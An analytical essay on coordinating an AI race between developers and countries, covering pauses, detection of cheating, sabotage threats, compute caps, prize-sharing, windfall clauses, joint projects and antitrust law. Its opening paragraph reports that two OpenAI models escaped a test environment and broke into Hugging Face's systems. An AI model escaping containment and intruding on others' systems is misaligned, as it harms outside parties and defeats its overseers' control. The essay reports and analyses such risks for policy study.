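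Damage from AI is sometimes visible. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The incident supports act65's concern as much as it answers it, because a failure confined to OpenAI's own data centres would have had no outside victim to notice it.

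### Catching a breach in time

Early detection might deter a cheat even if fines would not, because the others could respond before its lead became decisive. Within the United States, the AI Futures Project would rely mainly on auditors inside the companies and protection for whistleblowers. Rival countries would need further checks, so the group's plan for a joint pause by the United States and China includes inspectors who count chips and would confine training to audited data centres.

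Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models such a pause as a game in which the only punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than mutual restraint is worth.

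That requirement is surprisingly modest, but it rises with the gain from cheating. If a successful breach were worth 10, the chance of timely detection would have to be 83 per cent, and if it were worth 100, over 98 per cent. Gan acknowledges that his values for survival and control are not based on evidence. Even at his figures, a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three, and a government afraid of permanent defeat might not accept that risk.

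The time available to respond to cheating also shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that one country starts six months behind. If it cheated on the first day, it would need twelve months to overtake the paused leader, because it could no longer learn from the leader's new work. But computing power keeps growing, so it would need only 8.6 months if it waited a year before cheating, and 5.7 months if it waited two years.

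As warning time shrinks, the countries need more inspection, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspection would let the agreement last about 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend the agreement from about 19 months to about 25. The AI Futures Project's proposed pause would last five years.

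Gan counts a paused leader as beaten once its rival overtakes it. But in his own calibration, the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. Cheating is decisive only if the rival can do something important with a temporary lead.

### Threats of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggested a harsher deterrent. Fudenberg and Koh cite their work among proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. The AI Futures Project's plan for a joint pause includes a similar arrangement, "mutually assured compute destruction", partly because chips would pile up.

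Sabotage does not require a court, and unlike a fine, it can take away the cheat's lead. In the example of three evenly matched developers with a 50 per cent chance of detection, suppose that they care only about the prize and that whoever detects a breach attacks the cheat's project. At a κ of 0.075, an attack that set the cheat back by just over six months would deter cheating. At a κ of 1, even destroying the project would not deter it. The cheat would have a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection and then a 91 per cent chance of winning, or about 45 per cent overall, compared with 33 per cent for complying. For the threat of destruction to deter cheating, the chance of detection would have to be at least 63 per cent.

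A real government would also fear the war that might follow, so a weaker threat could deter it. But the same fear might stop its rival from carrying out the threat. A country with protected missiles can absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, but act65 argues that a country could not retaliate once its rival had built a controllable superintelligence. It would have to attack before then, on early and uncertain evidence. A false alarm like Britain's in 1909 could lead it to bomb a data centre whose owner had kept the agreement.

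### Who could impose a limit

The United States government could probably bind American developers, and many of their employees would like it to have that power. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July 2026. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. But the letter does not call for any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want the option of a pause later, with a neutral body to check that every company has slowed down.

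In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Such a pact might conflict with competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output. Gan thinks his results support treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices, but he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A limit imposed by the government would raise fewer legal difficulties.

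On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings.

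Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It commits companies to safety checks but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, although its text allows that laws may follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also provides for outside auditors, who could become useful inspectors if a later law gave them a limit to enforce.

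An American law would not bind China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. The United States could therefore slow down alone for perhaps a year, but a longer slowdown would need Chinese agreement.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. An incident channel might help prevent a false alarm from causing an attack, but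 it doesn't set a limit for either country. The halibut convention shows that Canada and the United States can share a limit while each polices its own fleet. They could do this partly because neither expected the other to dominate it by catching a few extra tons of fish.

### Why a developer that is behind might refuse

An equal limit keeps developers in their present order. Suppose two developers are level and a third is six months behind. If all three slow down equally, the third has a 24 per cent chance of winning when κ is 0.075, but only about 0.1 per cent when κ is 1. It may believe that without the limit, a breakthrough would give it the same chance as the others.

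The laggard would also be safer under the limit, which might be reason enough to accept it. The earlier example of three labs assumed $100 billion for each lab and another $300 billion for the winner. With those values, the laggard's stake in an open race is $200 billion if no catastrophe occurs. The table shows each stake multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, using the risks that Gan calculated for racing and for a common rule. It leaves out any losses from waiting.

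| Chance of catastrophe | Value of an open race to the laggard | Value of the limit, κ = 0.075 | Value of the limit, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% in a race, 6% under the limit | $50 billion | $162 billion | $94 billion |
| 25% in a race, 4% under the limit | $150 billion | $166 billion | $96 billion |

The laggard should accept the limit in the more dangerous case, even if it has almost no chance of winning, but should refuse it in the less dangerous case if the contest is highly decisive. The hardest laggard to persuade is therefore one that doubts the danger but believes the prize is real. It may also suspect the leader's motives, as the Soviet Union suspected Baruch's.

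An agreement could let the laggard catch up first. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the laggard always races and the leader decides when to wait for it. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety research does. The leader waits only if the danger is great enough and safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it prefers to keep its lead and accept the risk. A leader may therefore refuse to wait when safety research is far behind, which is when waiting would do the most good. It would also be hard to persuade a government to let a laggard catch up if that government sees its lead as its main protection.

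### Whether limits would protect incumbents

How Washington has made its rules gives some support to the critics who think limits would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. In August 2026 the largest developers met officials at the White House to discuss how the government would regulate frontier models. Smaller AI companies complained that the resulting framework was private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

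The proposed limits could favour established companies even if nobody intended it. A new developer with few customers could not use 70 per cent of its computing power to serve them, so it would have to leave chips idle. Permits based on past use would give the largest shares to the companies that had used the most computing power.

This is a good reason to design the limits carefully, but it does not show that they would fail to make AI safer. Halibut quotas enriched their first owners and also ended the dangerous derby. A government could exempt companies far from the frontier, although it would have to watch for developers that grew quickly or split up to qualify. It could also auction the permits so that the public received the windfall. Christoph would spend the proceeds partly on auditors and infrastructure in countries that lack them. But an auction would let the richest developers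 outbid the rest, and the more decisive they thought the contest was, the more they would pay to keep rivals from getting permits.

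## Whether an indivisible prize can be shared

A developer that rejects an equal limit because it would finish last might accept one that came with a share of the winner's gains. Quotas divide inputs to the race, such as computing power, but competitors could also agree to divide the gains, as oil companies do when they unitize a field. Whether AI developers could make a similar agreement depends on what they hope to win.

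Profit is easy to divide. If AI generates $900 billion in profit, three companies can take $300 billion each and none of the money loses its value.

Control over decisions is harder to divide. Suppose three partners own 55, 25 and 20 per cent of an AI company and decide by simple majority. The largest partner wins every vote, so the other two have no power despite owning 45 per cent. If a decision needs 70 per cent instead, the largest partner must persuade one of the others, and the two smaller partners have equal influence although their holdings differ. Voting rules can give every partner some say in whether to switch on a new system, but the partners must still either switch it on or leave it off.

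Dominance over all rivals may be an indivisible prize, meaning one that loses its value or cannot be held at all if it is split. The United States and China cannot each dominate the other, but both can be safe from domination. A government that races mainly out of fear could therefore get what it wants without winning, as long as nobody else wins either. This outcome would not satisfy a government that wants to rule the others.

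### Side payments, lotteries and commitment

Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars over thrones and territory. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that dispute $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each state more than $30 is better for both than war.

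States cannot split a throne, but Fearon points out that they can usually compensate the loser with money or a concession on another issue, take turns, or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Rival princes could in principle have taken turns on the Spanish throne, instead of the dispute over it leading to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon thinks that domestic politics ruled this out and that few international disputes are indivisible by nature.

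Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a bargain exists even when the prize cannot be split. If country A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a territory worth 100 in a war that destroyed a fifth of the territory's value, fighting would be worth 48 to A and 32 to its rival, B. Drawing lots at the same odds would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, and fighting would still be worth 32, so it would have a reason to start the war that the lottery was meant to avoid. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves legal costs only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. He concludes that the real obstacle is a commitment problem, the difficulty of reaching a bargain when one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

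Two AI developers could draw lots for the right to build superintelligence, but the loser would still have its chips and researchers. A promise to share the winner's gains would be even harder to trust, because the winner might no longer need to keep it.

Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can make peaceful bargains impossible. In a simplified version of his argument, two equally strong countries must divide benefits worth 10 this year and 90 later. A war would destroy a fifth of the total and give the winner the rest, so fighting now is worth 40 to each country on average. One country is about to become stronger. It can give its rival all of this year's 10, but the rival will not believe a promise that the rising country will later take less than it could win by force.

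If the rising country will have a 70 per cent chance of winning a later war, it could get about 50 of the remaining 90 by fighting then. It can therefore credibly promise its rival the other 40. With this year's 10, the rival would get 50 in all, which is more than it would get by fighting now. If the rising country's chance will be 95 per cent, the most it can credibly offer is about 32 in all, and the rival does better by attacking at once. A decisive strategic advantage would be a more extreme case, because a country certain of winning later with almost no losses could credibly offer only this year's 10.

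Repeated dealings would not help much either. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can rely on the threat of later retaliation, because he would be dead.

Sometimes the bargain itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. Fearon argues that strategic territory can look indivisible for this reason. In his analysis, this leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the military odds. Otherwise the sides can trade land in small pieces and keep the odds steady.

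Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sees a similar difficulty in bargaining with AI systems. If such systems wanted the right to improve themselves, even limited permission would make them more powerful in the next negotiation. Developers that divided AI capability among themselves would face the same problem, since any of them might use its share to get the rest. Money is safer to divide, although a developer could still use its share to buy chips and increase its AI capability.

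### How much the winner should pay

Sharing the prize can slow a race considerably if a court can enforce payment. In 1982 the economist Dale Mortensen worked out that the winner should pay each of the other competitors the value of the chance of winning they still had just before the race was won.

Suppose the prize is worth 90 million dollars, and just before the finish each of three firms has a position in the race worth 20 million. A firm that wins and pays no compensation goes from 20 million to 90 million, a gain of 70 million. The three firms together gain only 30 million, because their positions were already worth 60 million. If the winner pays each loser 20 million, it keeps 50 million and also gains 30 million, so it has no reason to race faster than is best for the three together. Losing is then as good as remaining in an undecided race, and under that condition the firms in Doraszelski's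 model neither overinvest nor underinvest.

The rule is hard to apply because someone has to estimate what each loser's chance was worth, and the losers will exaggerate. A fixed share is simpler. In the earlier three-firm contest for 90 million dollars, each firm spent 20 million and expected a profit of 10 million. If an agreement split half the prize equally, guaranteeing each firm 15 million, they would compete only for the other 45 million. Each would spend 10 million, so total spending would fall from 60 million to 30 million. Each firm's expected profit would double to 20 million, which is the guaranteed 15 million plus a one-in-three chance of 45 million, minus the 10 million it spent.

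The labs in Gan's model would slow down for the same reason. If they shared half of the $300 billion prize equally, they would compete only for the other $150 billion. A month's delay would then cost a lab $3 billion instead of $5.5 billion, as if the contest were half as decisive. By Gan's figures, that would lengthen the period he studies from 18 months to about 29.

Dubey and Sahi (2024) make the general point in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games* that payments agreed in advance and dependent on the outcome can make every player better off. They also warn that very many outcomes may be stable under such payments. Competitors who all want to share a prize may therefore still argue for a long time about how to divide it, as oil companies do over their percentages.

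### Enmity and safety

Halving what firms spend does not necessarily halve the risks they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

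A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the gain is 0.01*se*/μ. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, a loss of 0.01/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

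*s* = μ/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. A higher μ makes teams safer because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

With five teams and μ at 1, an enmity of 1 leads every team to choose a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, teams choose 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent, because they have less to gain by overtaking one another but a disaster would be as bad for them as before. Having fewer teams also reduces the danger. Two teams would run a 50 per cent risk at an enmity of 1 and no risk at 0.5.

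Giving the losers a share of the prize lowers enmity, but the share has to be large to have much effect. The next table applies the formula to five teams that care only about their own part of a prize worth 100. They divide some of the prize equally in advance, and the winner gets the rest.

| Part left for the winner | Winner's total | Each loser's total | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
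| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 0.83 | 76% |
| 20 | 36 | 16 | 0.56 | 64% |
| 10 | 28 | 18 | 0.36 | 44% |
| 5 | 24 | 19 | 0.21 | 4% |

Sharing half the prize halved spending in the three-firm contest, but here it lowers the risk by only 4 percentage points. The winner keeps less, so it loses less if its AI causes a disaster, and this offsets most of the benefit. With two teams, sharing would lower the risk more, from 50 to 25 per cent.

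Enmity falls more easily when the losers benefit from a rival's success without taking anything from the winner. A medical discovery or greater trust between two governments might have this effect. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. Their model is very simple, with one prize and one choice of safety level, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it suggests that a small payment to the losers would do little to make a crowded race safer.

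### Promises to share profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. For example, a company might promise half of any annual profit above $1 trillion, so it would give away $1 trillion of a $3 trillion profit. A company gives up little by making such a promise while no company is near the threshold.

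The money would go to people in general instead of to the losing developers. In the three-firm contest, if the winner had to give away half the prize, the firms would compete for 45 million dollars instead of 90 million, and total spending would halve no matter who received the money. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the clause would not make the teams any safer unless they valued what the public received. The winner would keep 50 and the losers would still get nothing, so enmity would stay at 1.

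A more serious problem is how to make the winner pay. A court can enforce the Windfall Clause against an ordinary company, even a very rich one, but not against a company able to overthrow the government or a government that had taken over the winning system. The clause is therefore a reasonable way to share commercial profits, but it offers little protection against a winner with a decisive strategic advantage.

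Cross-ownership, in which competitors own parts of one another, would set how the prize is shared before anyone won it. Suppose the owners of the three firms swap shares until each group holds 60 per cent of its own firm and 20 per cent of each rival. If each group runs its firm to maximise the value of all its holdings, total spending falls from 60 million dollars to 40 million. If each group held a third of every firm, no group would gain by outspending the others.

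Such arrangements are plausible, since Google invested in Anthropic while building competing models. But somebody has to enforce shareholders' rights. A winner powerful enough to ignore the courts could cancel its rivals' shares, and a government could nationalise the company. A small stake also gives its owner no control over how fast the other company works.

### Payment in advance

Collecting the money during the race avoids relying on the winner, and it can work just as well as charging the winner. Rasmusen (1987), in *Excessive Productive Search*, models people who search for a limited number of good jobs. Whoever takes one makes the others search for longer, so too many people search. A government can correct this by taxing everyone who finds a good job or by taxing people for as long as they search. With the right rates, the two taxes have the same effect.

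In the three-firm contest, a government could tax each firm an amount equal to its spending on the race. Racing would cost twice as much, so each firm would spend 10 million dollars instead of 20 million and pay another 10 million in tax. If the government then gave each firm a fixed 10 million, the firms would spend and expect to earn the same amounts as under an agreement that guaranteed them half the prize, but the winner would owe nothing at the end.

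For AI, the equivalent would be a tax on the computing power that developers use for capability research. A government would need to know how much they used, so the tax would share many of the problems of a cap on computing power. The government would also need authority over every important competitor, which neither Washington nor Beijing has.

A leading country could instead pay its rival directly to stop racing. But the rival could take the money and carry on. Paying in instalments would limit that risk, but the leader might stop paying once the rival could no longer catch up.

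### Joint control

OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first. Keeping this promise would end part of the race without any payment. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter does not define such a project or specify how close it would have to be. The charter says only that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

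OpenAI would therefore have wide discretion to decide that no rival qualified, and after years of competing with a rival, it might find reasons to doubt that rival's values. The promise also gives OpenAI no share of the result. If OpenAI wanted a share, it would have to negotiate before it began to help, because the other project would have a reason to offer one only while OpenAI could still keep racing.

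A jointly owned project would settle these questions at the start. The usual precedent is Intelsat, founded in 1964, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. Members invested and received returns in proportion to their shares. The United States, which had most of the technology, began with about 61 per cent. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

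Members of a joint AI project could divide its costs, revenue and computing time much as the owners of a unitized oil field do. Merging teams would also reduce the number of competitors. In the example by Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 1, merging five teams into two would lower the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent, and merging all five into one would eliminate it. A real project would still face technical risks and political pressure to hurry, but no member would have to cut corners to beat another.

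Joint control can also prevent any one member from becoming a winner who might refuse to pay. The members could spread the data centres across several countries and require several governments to approve each important use of the system. No member would have to trust another's promise about what it would do after gaining a decisive advantage, because none would hold that advantage alone.

But a member could try to seize the project and might thereby gain power over all the other members. This was less of a danger with Intelsat, because a country that took over a communications satellite would have gained only some telephone circuits. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have guarded against a similar danger by spreading atomic plants across several countries. A trained AI model is harder to protect in this way because a member could secretly copy it. The copy would be of little use without a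 great many chips, so the project would have to control those as well.

Countries outside the project would have further reason to worry, because a joint American and Chinese project might prevent war between its members while giving them power over everyone else. Excluded countries could demand shares, but each new member would dilute existing members' control and add another place from which someone might steal the model.

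### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

Rivals would not have to trust a winner's promise if none of them got far enough ahead to break it. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were once expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. This gave the others less reason to attack before the balance of power shifted further.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, applies a similar idea to AI. In its model, a leading country and a lagging one can each do research that may produce useful discoveries but may also cause accidents that harm both. After enough discoveries, one country reaches "transformative AI", which benefits it permanently and harms the other. Neither knows how many discoveries this will take.

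Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its earlier ones, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research, and both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

A bargain to share knowledge would sometimes succeed where cash payments would fail. Suppose a laggard would give up the race once it was five discoveries behind, so the leader would have no reason to keep paying it. A laggard that was four behind would see that the leader's next discovery would end the payments, so it would start racing while it still had a chance. Expecting this, the leader would stop paying when the gap was three. The same reasoning applies to each smaller gap, so the countries would never make the deal. Sharing knowledge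 avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader cheats.

The size of the gap also matters in other ways. In one of the cases Stafford and Trager calculate, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race to give anything away.

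Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the yearly penalty for losing in this case from 4 to 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard allowed a deal, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share its discoveries. The bargain also fails when ordinary AI advances are too valuable, because the laggard then wants to do its own research and the leader wants to keep its discoveries to itself.

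The bargain can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, as long as transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would do enough harm. It can also sometimes survive when the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, if the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule. But a laggard that thinks transformative AI is near has more to gain by cheating, so the bargain is most likely to fail when the race is most dangerous.

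The bargain also does not divide the final prize. The leader keeps its last discovery and reaches transformative AI first, while the laggard has received only the benefits of earlier technology. Those benefits may be enough if coming second just means lower profits, but a country that expected the winner to rule it would need a much better offer.

Keeping rivals close in capability also carries a risk. Armstrong and colleagues also examined a race in which everyone knows how capable each team is. In that race, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. At an enmity of 0.2, a leader that is 0.1 ahead would also choose 0.5. So a knowledge-sharing deal that kept rivals close might make the race more dangerous if the deal collapsed,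 unless it had also made them less afraid of losing.

Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and countries with nuclear technology promised to share its peaceful uses. The first American and Soviet draft focused on the ban, but other countries refused to accept the ban without something in return. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

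The treaty is only moderately good evidence for an AI bargain. Military alliances also persuaded countries to do without the bomb, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of these studies also found that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. More important, several rival powers already had nuclear weapons in 1968, so giving up the bomb did not mean giving one country permanent control of the world.

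### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that tried to share the prize privately could break competition law, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing their good and bad effects on competition.

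A contract to pause research whenever a model failed a safety test might count as an illegal restriction of output. A company could decide on its own to pause without much legal risk, and a pause required by law would not violate the Sherman Act. OpenAI's promise to stop competing is less risky than its promise to help, because helping would probably require an agreement with the other developer. Cross-ownership could also violate the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers and acquisitions that harm competition.

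Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of deals to share a prize. Companies that share a prize spend less on competing, so in an ordinary market customers would wait longer for worse products. An antitrust exemption for AI would have to let companies slow dangerous research without letting them fix chatbot prices.

Felstead suggests several ways to do this. A 1993 law already applies the rule of reason to joint research projects and lets them limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could add a narrow exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew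 in December 2024, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

AI companies can already cooperate to some extent. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably survive a legal challenge. The proposed exemptions would protect more of that work and perhaps a pause, but they would not allow rivals to pool their profits. Congress could make the winner share by taxing very large AI profits. This would require no agreement between the companies, but a Chinese winner would not have to pay the tax.
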